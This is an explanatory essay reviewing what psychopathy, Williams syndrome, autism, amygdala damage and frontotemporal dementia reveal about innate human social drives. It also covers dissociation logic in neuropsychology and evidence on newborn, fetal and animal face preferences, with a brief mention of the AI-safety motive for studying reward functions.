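# What psychopathy, Williams syndrome, autism and brain damage reveal about human social instincts

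## Social instincts and the conditions that alter them

Social instincts are innate drives and reactions that concern other people. Likely examples are newborns' interest in faces and toddlers' wariness of strangers. Most people have roughly the same social instincts, which makes it hard to tell one instinct from another. A few conditions alter them: psychopathy, Williams syndrome, autism, damage to the amygdala (a brain structure), and one form of dementia. Researchers cannot ethically damage someone's brain to see what happens, so they study people whose instincts disease or genetics has already changed. Marsh (2013), in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, calls such cases "natural experiments".

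Two people illustrate how widely social instincts can vary. Molly (a pseudonym) is 30, lives with her parents in a rural Australian town and has Williams syndrome, a genetic condition. *Williams syndrome* (Kozel, Barak and colleagues, 2021) includes an interview in which a parent says strangers are a big worry because "Molly accepts everyone as her best friend". The other person is a bank robber with psychopathy, whose interview with the psychologist Robert Hare is quoted by Marsh. The robber noticed signs of fear in bank tellers, who would shake or become tongue-tied, but they did not trouble him. One teller vomited over the money, and he said she must have been "pretty messed up inside", "but I don't know why".

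The robber illustrates the difference between what psychologists call cognitive and affective empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels or thinks, whether or not one cares. Affective empathy is having a feeling in response to another person's feeling. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* describes a common proposal that people with psychopathy lack affective but not cognitive empathy, while the reverse is true of autistic people.

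The proposal is too simple for psychopathy. Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, pooled 477 records covering 142,692 people. Samples high in psychopathy scored lower on both kinds of empathy, by about 0.40 of a standard deviation on affective empathy and 0.22 on cognitive empathy. Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, asked 204 Spanish prisoners to name mental states from photographs of eyes and found no clear link between their performance and psychopathy. Marsh reports that people with psychopathy are on average worse than others at recognising fear in a face, body or voice. So the robber, though a real case, is probably not typical of people with psychopathy.

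Even the affective deficit is in dispute. *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (2025) is a systematic review of 66 studies of people scored on Hare's psychopathy checklist. In the passages quoted by Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, the most consistently replicated result was no effect. Campos and colleagues included a wider range of samples than the checklist studies, which may explain some of the disagreement.

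### Drives, learning and adult desires

An innate drive is a genetically specified circuit that makes some situations rewarding or unpleasant before any learning. Hunger is a clear example. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Steven Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, that becomes active when the body is short of food. These neurons produce the sensation of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduce growth and fertility.

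Nothing in that circuit refers to noodle soup. A child eats many things, some of which relieve the hunger, and the child's brain gradually links that relief with the sights, smells and places that came before it. Twenty years later, the same person wants the soup from one particular shop enough to cross town for it. This adult desire grew out of innate hunger and a learned link between the shop and relief, and nobody could have predicted it from the person's genes.

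Innate traits can still change. In *Innateness in Mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers points out that people dislike bitter tastes and chilli from the start but can learn to enjoy both.

Social drives, if they exist, should work in a similar way. Byrnes's main example is a drive to feel liked or admired, especially by people one likes or admires in turn. In an adult it might surface as a wish to win a regional chess title. Byrnes has several reasons for thinking the drive itself is innate:

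- Children crave admiration from a very young age, including when it gets them nothing.
- Adults do not want it in proportion to its usefulness. Byrnes would be more pleased to learn of a film star's secret good opinion than of an obscure official's, even if the official were better placed to help.
- The desire seems to turn up in every culture.
- Its strength varies a great deal between people, as sensitivity to pain does, and some people with psychopathy seem to lack it almost entirely.

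Most of this evidence comes from introspection and parents' experience, and the last point is the weakest, since learned habits also vary between people. Byrnes's firmer evidence comes from rodents, in which groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can coordinate whole social reactions. It is still a conjecture that human social drives have the same layout.

Social instincts need to be distinguished from the behavior they help produce, because researchers mostly observe the behavior. A man who avoids parties may have little appetite for company, or he may want company very much but have had many bad experiences at parties.

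### Several innate drives, or mostly learning?

One view is that human sociality rests on several innate drives, each with its own circuitry and strength, rather than on a single trait of sociability. If so, someone could be drawn to people but fail to notice signs that one of them is dangerous, or could want company but feel nothing when a companion is hurt.

The rival view is that people learn much of social life by the same general methods they use to learn everything else. Philosophers call its defenders empiricists and their opponents nativists. Carruthers explains that both camps accept that some learning mechanisms are innate, since nobody can learn how to learn from nothing. They disagree about whether those mechanisms are few and general or numerous and specialised.

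Cecilia Heyes, one of the empiricists Carruthers lists, argued in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people acquire imitation and the reading of other minds from their culture, much as they acquire literacy. But she also allows for a modest genetic inheritance that includes greater social tolerance and a bias of attention towards faces and voices. This leaves considerably less disagreement about social drives. Researchers disagree most fiercely about social skills, and a person could learn all those skills and still depend on an innate drive for a reason to use them.

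Carruthers relies on three kinds of evidence that a trait is innate: natural selection would plausibly have favoured it, it emerges reliably across very different upbringings, and it appears early in infancy, before there has been much chance to learn it. The philosopher Paul Griffiths has objected that traits often have some of these properties without the others, and that people who use the word "innate" are prone to infer one from another. Carruthers replies by using "innate" to mean "unlearned" and treating the three properties as evidence that a trait is unlearned. This seems a fair solution, though it leaves out some difficult cases, such as social motives that first appear at puberty. These could come from maturation or from experience, and Carruthers sets them aside because it is so hard to tell which.

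Byrnes came to the subject from AI safety. Anyone who builds a brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) has to choose its reward function, the rule that determines which events count as good or bad for a learning system. Byrnes proposes working out how human social instincts operate as one starting point, though not necessarily copying all of them (status-seeking, for instance). People in whom one drive is weak or missing give some idea of how an AGI with a faulty copy of these instincts might behave.

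### The conditions

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, lack of remorse and, in most definitions, antisocial behaviour. Its most visible social sign is indifference to harm, including harm the person has just done. Psychopathy is not a separate diagnosis in the American psychiatric manual, the DSM. The nearest entry is antisocial personality disorder, but Viding and McCrory (2017) point out in *Understanding the development of psychopathy* that only a minority of people with that diagnosis meet the criteria for psychopathy.

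The standard measure of psychopathy is the revised version of Hare's checklist. A trained rater scores 20 items from an interview and case files, and the usual threshold is 30 points out of 40. Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the instrument. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and found a prevalence of 4.5% overall, but only 1.2% with Hare's checklist. *Psychopathy* (2021), a review for clinicians, gives figures of about 1% for the general population and up to 25% for prisoners.

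None of these figures marks a natural boundary, because psychopathic traits seem to vary continuously across the population. The checklist also probably misses some callous people who have stayed out of trouble, because Hare developed it in prisons and it awards points for juvenile delinquency and revoked parole.

Viding and McCrory think it wrong to call any child a psychopath, because a child's personality can still change. Researchers instead use the term callous-unemotional (CU) traits, meaning low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion. These traits raise the risk of adult psychopathy but don't make it certain. Both genes and upbringing contribute, and no gene produces psychopathy directly.

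Williams syndrome has a much simpler origin. A stretch of chromosome 7 is lost when an egg or sperm forms, leaving the child with one copy of 25 to 27 genes instead of two. Kozel and colleagues cite a Norwegian estimate of 1 in 7,500 births, while *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome* gives a range of 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 20,000. Doctors in the United States and Australia now typically diagnose the syndrome at around age one. About three quarters of older children and adults with the syndrome have an intellectual disability, and many have heart disease.

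Friendliness towards strangers is the most noticeable social sign of Williams syndrome, but it does not make social life easy. In one survey that Kozel and colleagues cite, 73% of parents said that other people had victimised their child, and Molly describes being bullied a lot. *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* adds that children with the syndrome have trouble keeping friends, probably partly because they have poor awareness of personal space and prefer to play alone.

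Clinicians diagnose autism from lasting differences in social communication, together with restricted or repetitive behaviour and interests, all beginning in early childhood. A common worldwide estimate is about one person in 100, but American health authorities counted about one in 31 eight-year-olds in 2022. Much of the gap reflects how broadly countries define autism and how actively they look for it. Autism runs strongly in families, and many genes contribute. Its signs vary more than those of any other condition discussed here. One child makes little eye contact, while another talks eagerly and at length but without the usual give and take.

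Damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain is extremely rare. It can follow an infection or surgery, but the best-studied cases come from Urbach–Wiethe disease, an inherited disorder with a few hundred reported patients, some of whom develop calcium deposits in both amygdalae. The age of onset depends on the cause, and Marsh notes that most brain lesions happen in late adolescence or adulthood, after much of a person's social learning is over. The most striking social sign is a lack of wariness towards people others would avoid.

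Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) is a degenerative brain disease that changes conduct and empathy before it affects memory. It usually begins between 45 and 65, in people with previously unremarkable social behaviour. Frontotemporal dementia of all types affects an estimated 15 to 20 per 100,000 people in that age group, and the behavioural variant is the most common type. A husband or wife is often the first to notice, when a considerate partner becomes tactless or stops reacting to other people's distress. A minority of patients inherit a mutation that causes the disease, and for the rest the cause is mostly unknown.

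These conditions differ in their causes and in how they are identified. Williams syndrome has a genetic cause that a laboratory test can confirm. Amygdala damage and bvFTD are lesions, sometimes caused by a faulty gene. Amygdala damage is usually stable, while bvFTD spreads. Clinicians define psychopathy, CU traits and autism by behaviour alone. All three are substantially heritable, but no scan or blood test can establish that a person has them, and the causes may differ between people with the same label.

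### The brain regions involved

Seven regions come up repeatedly in research on these conditions. The descriptions of the first five largely follow Viding and McCrory.

- The amygdala, a pair of small structures deep in the temporal lobes, helps tag events as important or threatening.
- The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, quickly links things with reward or punishment and corrects the link when circumstances change.
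- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, represents how good or bad something feels when the thing itself is not present.
- The insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, tracks the state of the body and probably contributes to the unpleasant feeling of seeing someone in pain.
- The striatum, deep in the brain, adjusts behaviour towards things that promise a reward.
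- The hypothalamus controls hunger, body temperature and hormones, and in rodents it also contains circuits for social behaviour.
- The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, runs fast reactions such as startle and freezing, and does some crude early processing of sights and sounds.

One-line descriptions like these make the regions look more independent than they are. Viding and McCrory stress that most emotional and empathic processes depend on several areas working together, so weak activity in one area on a brain scan does not show that a particular drive is located there.

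## What a disorder can show about separate components

Suppose a disease leaves someone indifferent to other people's distress but as fond of company as before. We might infer that the brain has separate components for responding to distress and for wanting company. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain injury, have relied on this kind of inference since the 1960s. It can go wrong in several ways, and researchers disagree about how well it works for conditions present from conception.

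### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, a person or group does badly at one task but normally at another. A double dissociation adds a second person or group with the reverse pattern. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, gives an example from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could still repeat six digits in order but could not form new long-term memories. This fitted what most psychologists then believed, that information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. But after a head injury, another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits, yet still learned new material normally. If the standard view had been right, KF's long-term learning should have failed too.

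An invented example shows why the reverse pattern matters. It has two tests, each scored out of 100. In one, people spot faces in cluttered photographs, and in the other, they judge which faces look threatening.

| | Spotting faces | Judging threat |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 98 | 90 |
| Group A | 95 | 60 |
| Group B | 60 | 88 |
| Group C | 10 | 30 |

Group A's results could mean that it has lost a component that detects threat, or just that judging threat is harder than the other test. If both tests depend on one general capacity for processing faces, mild damage to that capacity could lower scores on the harder test and barely affect the easier one.

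Group C does better at judging threat than at spotting faces, which looks like the reverse of group A's pattern. This pattern doesn't rule out a single capacity behind both skills, because group C does worse than group A on both tests. Perhaps face-spotting survives mild damage to that capacity and then collapses, while threat judgement declines steadily. Group A would then have mild damage and group C severe damage. Davies credits this point to the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice.

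Group B does rule out a single capacity behind both scores, assuming that more of that capacity never lowers either score. Group B judges threat better than group A, so it must have more of the capacity. But it spots faces worse, so it must also have less, which is a contradiction. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a general version of this proof. The proof requires a crossover between the groups, with differences too large to be chance.

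Even a genuine crossover does not show that two tasks use wholly separate systems. Chater (2003) points out in *How much can we learn from double dissociations?* that one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, though everyone digests both foods with the same gut. Backup strategies can also produce a crossover. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write on a blackboard, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot pick fruit. Yet healthy people use their legs and right hand for both jobs. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports that systematic damage to a simple electrical system produced double dissociations that need not match the system's real parts.

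Davies accepts that such counterexamples are possible but doesn't think they invalidate the method. No science deduces its theories from data with certainty, and a double dissociation can still support one theory over another, as the case of KF did. This seems right. Chater's example of prawns and peanuts is also a weaker objection to a theory of innate drives than to a theory of large, self-contained mental systems, because a drive could be a very small circuit attached to machinery for perception, memory and planning that all the drives share.

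### Damage in adulthood and differences from conception

Researchers usually assume that a brain injury in an adult has removed or weakened parts of a normal mind without adding new ones, which is reasonable for someone tested soon after a stroke. An adult lesion therefore shows what a mature brain needs to keep doing something, but it is much weaker evidence of what a child's brain needs to learn to do it. For example, a structure could be essential for learning whom to distrust but unnecessary for remembering it.

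A genetic condition alters how abilities are learned. In *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders* (1998), the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argues that a small early difference can reshape all later development. One of her examples is a computer model of vision with two channels that received identical input and initially differed only in how quickly their activity changed. With training, the fast channel came to represent where objects were and the slow channel what they were. Damage to the trained model could then remove one ability and spare the other, even though the model started with neither.

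Karmiloff-Smith's other example is a Costa Rican family in which about half the members gradually went deaf because of a single mutation. The affected gene helps cells maintain their rigidity. The slightly faulty protein it produces works well enough in most of the body, but the hair cells of the ear are unusually sensitive to a loss of rigidity. Anyone who looked only at the symptoms might mistake it for a gene for hearing.

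Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, criticise the assumption, which they call "residual normality", that when one ability fails to develop, the rest of the mind develops as usual. Their best example is face recognition in Williams syndrome. People with the syndrome scored in the normal range on standard tests, and researchers described the ability as spared. Closer study found that they reached those scores in an unusual way. They were better at recognising faces from single features than from the arrangement of features, a difference that comparison participants did not show.

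Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith also trained small neural networks to form past tenses in an artificial language modelled on English, and damaged them either before or after training. Removing 2.5% of the connections after training reduced accuracy on regular verbs to about 90%. They had to remove 80% before training to do the same harm, because the network could learn with whatever connections remained. Noise, by contrast, did more harm before training. A level that prevented an untrained network from learning anything still left a trained one getting most verbs right.

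In a further experiment the network had two routes, one better suited to regular verbs and the other to irregular ones. When the researchers damaged one route before training, the healthy route took over some of its work, and performance fell on every type of verb. Residual normality did not hold in this network, but it may still hold in children. The psychologists Christine Temple and Harald Clahsen replied in *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003) that the evidence from actual disorders supports residual normality.

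Max Coltheart and a colleague, Jackson, had offered a different defence, arguing that one can work out what is wrong with a mind now without knowing how it came to be that way. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith agree that this is possible in principle, but they complain that researchers who take residual normality for granted stop testing as soon as they see a normal score.

They also describe when residual normality would hold, for instance when two components work so differently that neither could do the other's job. Innate social drives may be like this, since a circuit that makes company pleasant seems a poor substitute for one that makes another's pain unpleasant. Karmiloff-Smith's argument also mainly concerns the neocortex and higher-level thinking, whereas Byrnes places the core of social drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Her critique is therefore probably stronger against claims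 about adult social skills than against claims about drives.

A selective difference in early infancy is therefore still informative, because its effects have had less time to spread. But such differences are hard to find. Karmiloff-Smith, D'Souza and colleagues report that infants with different genetic conditions share many neural and social deficits, even when older children with those conditions look quite different. An early cause can also disappear. Karmiloff-Smith suggests that a brief delay in processing rapid sounds could disrupt a child's grammar for years after the hearing problem has resolved.

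### Patients, comparison groups and diagnoses

Some lesions are so rare that researchers have to rely on single patients. Studying patients individually also makes sense because brain injuries are never identical, and *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* notes that a group's average may describe none of its members. But a single patient may have been unusual before the injury or have learned to compensate for it since. Even twins with the same amygdala damage can have different symptoms. In *Wanted*, John Crawford and colleagues propose that researchers should report a dissociation only if a patient's scores on two tasks differ significantly from each other. Otherwise, someone who scores just above the cut-off on one test and just below it on the other would qualify.

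Lesions also rarely stay within the structure researchers are studying. Two functions can fail together merely because they depend on neighbouring tissue, so joint loss is weak evidence for a shared component. This is a particular problem with a spreading disease such as bvFTD. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, adds that a lesion's size and cause, and the patient's age and education, can all distort comparisons.

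Intellectual disability makes it hard to choose a comparison group. A 20-year-old with Williams syndrome will do worse than typical 20-year-olds on many tests, for reasons unconnected with social instincts. Typical seven-year-olds might have the same mental age, but they have 13 fewer years of experience with people. The choice of group can affect whether researchers find a specific deficit. Researchers once reported that children with Williams syndrome had a specific problem with irregular past tenses such as "went". In a larger study, Thomas and colleagues found no such specific problem after they allowed for the children's delayed language, since all children master irregular verbs later than regular ones.

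A further problem is that one diagnosis can mix several causes. Astle and Fletcher-Watson (2020), in *Beyond the Core-Deficit Hypothesis in Developmental Disorders*, argue against looking for one core deficit behind each diagnosis. They think the idea persists partly because studies compare highly selected patients with controls. Bishop (2006), in *Developmental cognitive genetics*, describes an example from specific language impairment, a diagnosis for children with unexplained language difficulties. Some researchers had suggested that these children's trouble with basic hearing tasks caused their trouble with speech sounds. A twin study found that environment mattered more for the hearing problem and genes more for poor short-term memory for speech sounds, so one probably did not cause the other.

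Defining a disorder by behaviour can also make findings circular. Raters look for callousness when they assess psychopathy, so finding that people with psychopathy are callous is not evidence of a separate empathy component. To test for one, researchers need a measure that was not used in the diagnosis.

### Are autism and Williams syndrome mirror images?

Researchers often describe autism and Williams syndrome as opposites. *Neurobiology of social behavior abnormalities in autism and Williams syndrome* (Barak and Feng, 2016) characterises autism mainly by low sociability and Williams syndrome by high sociability. If sociability were a single scale, the two conditions would be at opposite ends.

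Autism and Williams syndrome contrast in some social traits but not all. Asada and Itakura (2012), in *Social Phenotypes of Autism Spectrum Disorders and Williams Syndrome*, reviewed studies of both conditions and found clear differences in preference for faces and eyes and in motivation to interact with people. But they also found similar problems with social understanding and communication, though some measures showed greater difficulties in autism. Benítez Burraco and Niego (2021), in *Autism and Williams syndrome*, likewise describe opposite social features alongside shared behavioural and cognitive deficits. They also found similar patterns of abnormal gene expression in the blood of people with the two conditions, but blood may be a poor guide to the brain.

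A direct comparison supports the same conclusion. *Symptoms of autism in Williams syndrome* (2024) compared 24 people with Williams syndrome, 24 with autism and 24 with ADHD, aged 9 to 53. Only three people in the Williams group met the criteria for autism, but most had autism-like difficulties with social communication, repetitive behaviour or sensory reactions. They also had high social motivation and often tried to start interactions.

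Some people have both Williams syndrome and autism. *Autistic Disorder in Patients with Williams-Beuren Syndrome* (2012), by Sylvie Tordjman and colleagues, describes nine French patients who had the usual Williams deletion and met the criteria for autism, including severe problems with social interaction. The researchers chose these patients because they had both diagnoses, so the study doesn't measure how common the combination is, but it shows that the deletion doesn't guarantee an outgoing, talkative person.

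Social motivation is on average higher than usual in Williams syndrome and lower in autism, but social understanding is often poor in both, so the two conditions are not mirror images. This pattern is hard to explain with a single scale of sociability, and it suggests that wanting company and understanding people depend on at least partly different things. It is not a double dissociation, because neither condition spares social understanding. Intellectual disability could also explain some of the difficulty in Williams syndrome but not in autism.

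### Judging a claimed component

No single finding can establish that a social drive is a separate component. The case for one becomes stronger as more of the following hold:

- The change is selective. Other abilities stay normal on tests of similar difficulty, and preferably another condition shows the reverse pattern. Williams syndrome does poorly here because it affects so much else.
- The change appears early, before a child has had much chance to learn it or compensate for it. Adult lesions cannot meet this standard, and frontal damage can have different effects depending on whether it happens in childhood or adulthood.
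- Researchers know the cause independently of the behaviour, as they do for Williams syndrome but not for psychopathy.
- Other teams find the same thing in new patients, using different tests. This matters most for amygdala damage, where a few people supply most of the evidence.
- More of the cause brings more of the effect. If a gene influences wariness of strangers, people with one, two and three copies might differ in that order. A missing gradient is weaker evidence against a component, since Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's networks could lose most of their connections before training and still learn regular verbs fairly well.

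## Turning towards faces and eyes

A social drive can only work if the brain registers that someone is there. To enjoy company, a newborn needs some way to tell people from objects before learning what a person is. Conspecific detection is the innate recognition, from simple cues such as faces, eyes and voices, that another member of one's species is present. The best evidence that humans have it comes from what babies look at in their first hours.

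### What newborns follow

In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) moved simple patterns past 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads more to follow a properly arranged face than either of two scrambled faces or a blank. The delivery staff and experimenters had worn partial masks, so the babies had seen very little of any real face.

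Psychologists largely ignored this result, partly because it was hard to reconcile with findings from older babies. In the usual tests, two-month-olds preferred faces but one-month-olds did not. If babies simply learned to like faces, the preference should not have been present at birth and absent a month later.

In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1991 with 24 newborns, who were 37 minutes old on average. Each baby lay on the experimenter's lap under a large protractor while a white, head-shaped card moved slowly to one side. The experimenter could not see which pattern was on the card. The babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees on average, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank for 21. So most of the effect came from having any pattern at all, and arranging the features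 as a face added less.

A second experiment, with 41 newborns at another hospital, tested what the babies were responding to. Their eyes followed a drawn face further than a face with its features in the wrong places, and further than three dark squares in an upside-down arrangement. For three squares placed where the eyes and mouth should be, the distance fell in between and did not differ reliably from any of the others. Head turns did not differ between the patterns this time. The older babies did not have a stronger preference than the younger ones, which counts against the preference being learned very quickly in the first hour.

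A much larger recent study also found a preference, but it was small. Khan, Tsompanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth*, showed 130 newborns, about 33 hours old, a video of a smiling woman next to a video of a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with swinging metal balls. The babies spent 54.75% of their looking time on the face, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. This difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so many babies must have preferred the toy. The videos also differed in many ways besides one showing a face.

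Newborns seem to pay particular attention to eyes. *Eye contact detection in humans from birth* (Teresa Farroni and colleagues, 2002) found that babies two to five days old looked longer at a face looking straight at them than at the same face looking away. *Cues for Early Social Skills* describes another experiment, in which newborns watched a talking face and were then offered a choice between that face and a new one. Of the babies whose talking face had looked at them, 10 out of 12 looked longer at the familiar face, compared with only 4 out of 12 when it had looked away. Groups of 12 are too small to settle much, but the result suggests that eye contact affects what newborns remember as well as where they look.

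### The two-process theory

Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, tried to explain why the preference seems to vanish at one month. They suspected that the two kinds of test measured different things. In a looking test, researchers time how long a baby looks at a single pattern straight ahead. In a following test, the baby has to keep turning to hold the pattern in view. Morton and Johnson gave both tests to babies of 5, 10 and 19 weeks, using a rotating chair for the following test, and compared the results with those from newborns.

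| Age | Following test | Looking test |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Face followed further | Mixed results in other studies |
| 5 weeks | Face followed further | No preference |
| 10 weeks | No preference | Face preferred |
| 19 weeks | No preference | Face looked at least |

A single preference that faded and came back would have produced the same dip in both tests. If the following test were simply more sensitive, it would have picked up a preference at 10 weeks too. Neither happened, and Morton and Johnson concluded that there were two mechanisms, one replacing the other. Their theory goes as follows:

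1. Babies are born with a crude detector, which they call CONSPEC. It contains very little information, perhaps just three dark blobs in the positions of two eyes and a mouth.
2. When something matching this pattern appears away from the centre of vision, the detector makes the baby turn towards it. It has no influence on how long a baby stares at something already straight ahead. Newborns cannot follow a moving object smoothly, so they keep making jumps to catch up with it, and each jump gives the detector another chance to act.
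3. Because the baby keeps turning to faces, a separate learning system, CONLERN, gets a lot of practice with them. This system need not be specialised for faces at all. It becomes expert on whatever it is shown.
4. In the second or third month, the cortex starts to control where the baby looks and suppresses the older pathway. The face preference in following tests disappears, and a learned preference appears in looking tests.
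5. By five months, the baby knows faces well enough to find a motionless drawing of one dull. When the researchers made the drawing's features move, the preference returned.

Morton and Johnson proposed that the detector depends on structures below the cortex, such as the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that helps direct the eyes. Their reasons were indirect. These structures seem to control much of a newborn's looking, and the colliculus can handle fairly complex visual information.

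The dip in babies' preference for faces is itself reasonably well supported. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reviews studies that used still pictures and finds a preference at birth, mostly no preference between one and three months, and a consistent preference after three and a half months. The reviewers add that very young babies are often sleepy or fussy, which could hide a preference.

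The theory is attractive because the genes need only encode enough to point the baby towards a face, and the baby can learn what a face is from its surroundings. Similarly, hunger is innate and a taste for noodle soup is learned, though here the innate part steers attention. The theory doesn't imply that newborns enjoy faces. Morton and Johnson say that "preference" in their experiments means only that the baby turns further or looks longer.

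### Are faces special, or just top-heavy?

Babies also like stripes, checkerboards and anything else with strong contrast at a scale they can see. They might prefer faces only because faces have large dark features on a pale background. Kathleen Kleiner tested this in 1987, as Morton and Johnson describe, by separating two properties of a picture. Any picture can be broken down into light and dark waves of different widths. The amplitude spectrum is how strong each wave is, and the phase spectrum is how the waves line up, which largely determines where the features appear. Kleiner made a hybrid with the wave strengths of a face and the alignment of a lattice. If only visibility mattered, newborns should have liked the hybrid as much as the real drawing of a face, but they looked at the face 69% of the time.

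Kleiner interpreted the data differently and thought visibility explained most of the newborns' choices. It clearly explains some of them, since Morton and Johnson found that a checkerboard designed for newborn eyes attracted them much more than a drawn face did. An innate interest in faces evidently doesn't have to be stronger than every other attraction.

Francesca Simion, Chiara Turati and their colleagues in Italy proposed a more serious alternative, that newborns prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half. Faces are top-heavy in this sense, with two eyes above one mouth, but so is a letter T. In one of their experiments, newborns preferred a meaningless arrangement near the top of a head outline to a face-like arrangement near the bottom, whereas a face detector should have led them to prefer the face-like one.

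Most of the classic experiments cannot distinguish the two accounts, because turning a face upside down also makes it bottom-heavy. An experiment could separate them with either of two comparisons:

- A face-like pattern against another pattern that is equally top-heavy but does not resemble a face. A face detector predicts a preference for the first, and a top-heavy bias predicts none.
- A bottom-heavy face, with small eyes and a large mouth, against a top-heavy pattern that is not a face. Here the accounts predict opposite choices.

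*Face detection mechanisms*, a review of work on people and animals, describes an asymmetrical pattern as another useful control, because faces are symmetrical as well as top-heavy.

The evidence so far is divided. *Origins of Knowledge* reports that newborns follow faces further than top-heavy patterns. *At First Sight* (Ronga, Poles and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of newborns' brain activity in which face-like patterns produced a stronger response, while other top-heavy patterns did not. Farroni's group also found that newborns prefer dark features on a pale background to the reverse. Real eyes and mouths usually look darker than the skin around them, and a simple top-heavy bias would not explain why contrast matters. But according to another review, *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning*, it is still unclear whether newborns prefer faces as such.

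Babies probably have both a general liking for top-heavy patterns and something more specific to faces. The difference matters less for the theory's later steps than the argument over it suggests, because in an ordinary home the top-heavy, high-contrast, moving thing in front of a baby is nearly always somebody's face. A learning system guided by either bias would get practice with faces.

### The fetal experiments

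If fetuses already prefer face-like patterns, the preference in newborns can't be explained by the few minutes they have spent looking at faces. Reid, Dunn and colleagues tested this in *The human fetus preferentially engages with face-like visual stimuli* (2017). They shone three red dots through the abdomens of pregnant women and moved the light sideways, away from the fetus's central vision. The dots formed a triangle, either with two on top, like eyes above a mouth, or upside down. Using ultrasound, the researchers counted how often each fetus turned its head towards or away from the light. In the 39 fetuses they analysed, about 34 weeks old, the number of turns towards the light minus the number away was higher for the face-like triangle (p = 0.005).

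The team started with 83 fetuses. They excluded 13 because of poor images and 29 that did not move and were probably in deep sleep. A correction later accounted for two more, whose recordings were corrupted. An earlier correction had replaced the published averages because of an error in a table, but the direction of the result did not change.

Scheel, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception*, thought the study had more fundamental problems. It had no control pattern that was not face-like, and it was unclear what the fetuses could see. Two of the critics told the Daily Beast, in *The viral fetuses recognize faces theory is wrong*, that the triangles may have looked more like blobs after passing through the mother's tissue. Blurring would make the two patterns more alike, and if the fetuses could not tell them apart, the positive result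 was probably due to chance or a flaw in the procedure.

Reid's team stood by its conclusions and said that the best test would be for another laboratory to repeat the work. Ronga and colleagues, in Turin, did so with the same arrangement of dots, but counted movements of the lens of the eye. They found more movement in response to the face-like triangle at 26, 31 and 37 weeks. This supports the original claim, but only modestly. The comparison across ages rested on 26 fetuses, after the team had excluded more than half of the younger ones because of poor images, sleep or too much movement. And because the face-like triangle was compared only with an upside-down one, the result fits a bias towards top-heavy patterns as well as it fits a face detector.

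Two smaller studies had different results. Reissland, Wood and colleagues, in *Effects of maternal mental health on fetal visual preference*, tested nine fetuses with more elaborate patterns of 12 lights. The fetuses turned their heads about twice as often to face-like patterns as to a striped control, whether the face was top-heavy or bottom-heavy. That would support a face detector, but nine fetuses are too few to settle it. A student project from the same group, Brownbridge's *Fetal reactions to face-like and non-face-like light stimuli* (2025), found no significant differences in five fetuses.

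*Face Processing in Prematurely Born Individuals* describes an experiment that also complicates the fetal finding. Two-day-old babies who were premature or had low birth weight turned less towards faces of any kind than full-term babies did and, unlike them, did not prefer normal faces to distorted ones. If fetuses have this preference at 26 weeks, premature babies might be expected to have it too, unless early birth or illness disrupts it. The fetal finding is best treated as no more than promising, but the case for an innate bias doesn't depend on it, because animal experiments can control visual experience far more strictly.

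### Animals reared without faces

Researchers can keep newly hatched chicks from seeing any face until the test. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) compared such chicks with human newborns to answer the objection that babies have already had hours of visual experience. The chicks approach face-like patterns, and *Face detection mechanisms* reports that young tortoises do too. This is surprising because tortoises get no parental care and so have little use for a mechanism that finds a parent. The bias may be an old vertebrate tendency to notice animals in general, which social species put to further use.

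Chicks and tortoises are distant relatives, though, and two experiments on monkeys are more directly relevant. They disagree.

For *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008), Yoichi Sugita raised infant macaques for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any faces. Their carers wore masks. When the monkeys then saw photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces to other objects and could tell individual faces apart in both species. After a month of seeing only human faces or only monkey faces, they became good at distinguishing that kind and had great difficulty with the other kind.

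Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised three macaques without letting them see faces, and scanned their brains (*Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, 2017). Monkeys normally develop patches of visual cortex that respond more to faces than to anything else. These monkeys did not, although they developed patches for other categories, including hands. They also didn't prefer to look at faces, and often looked instead at hands, which they had seen every day when their carers fed and handled them. Arcaro and colleagues concluded that looking at faces is not innate in monkeys.

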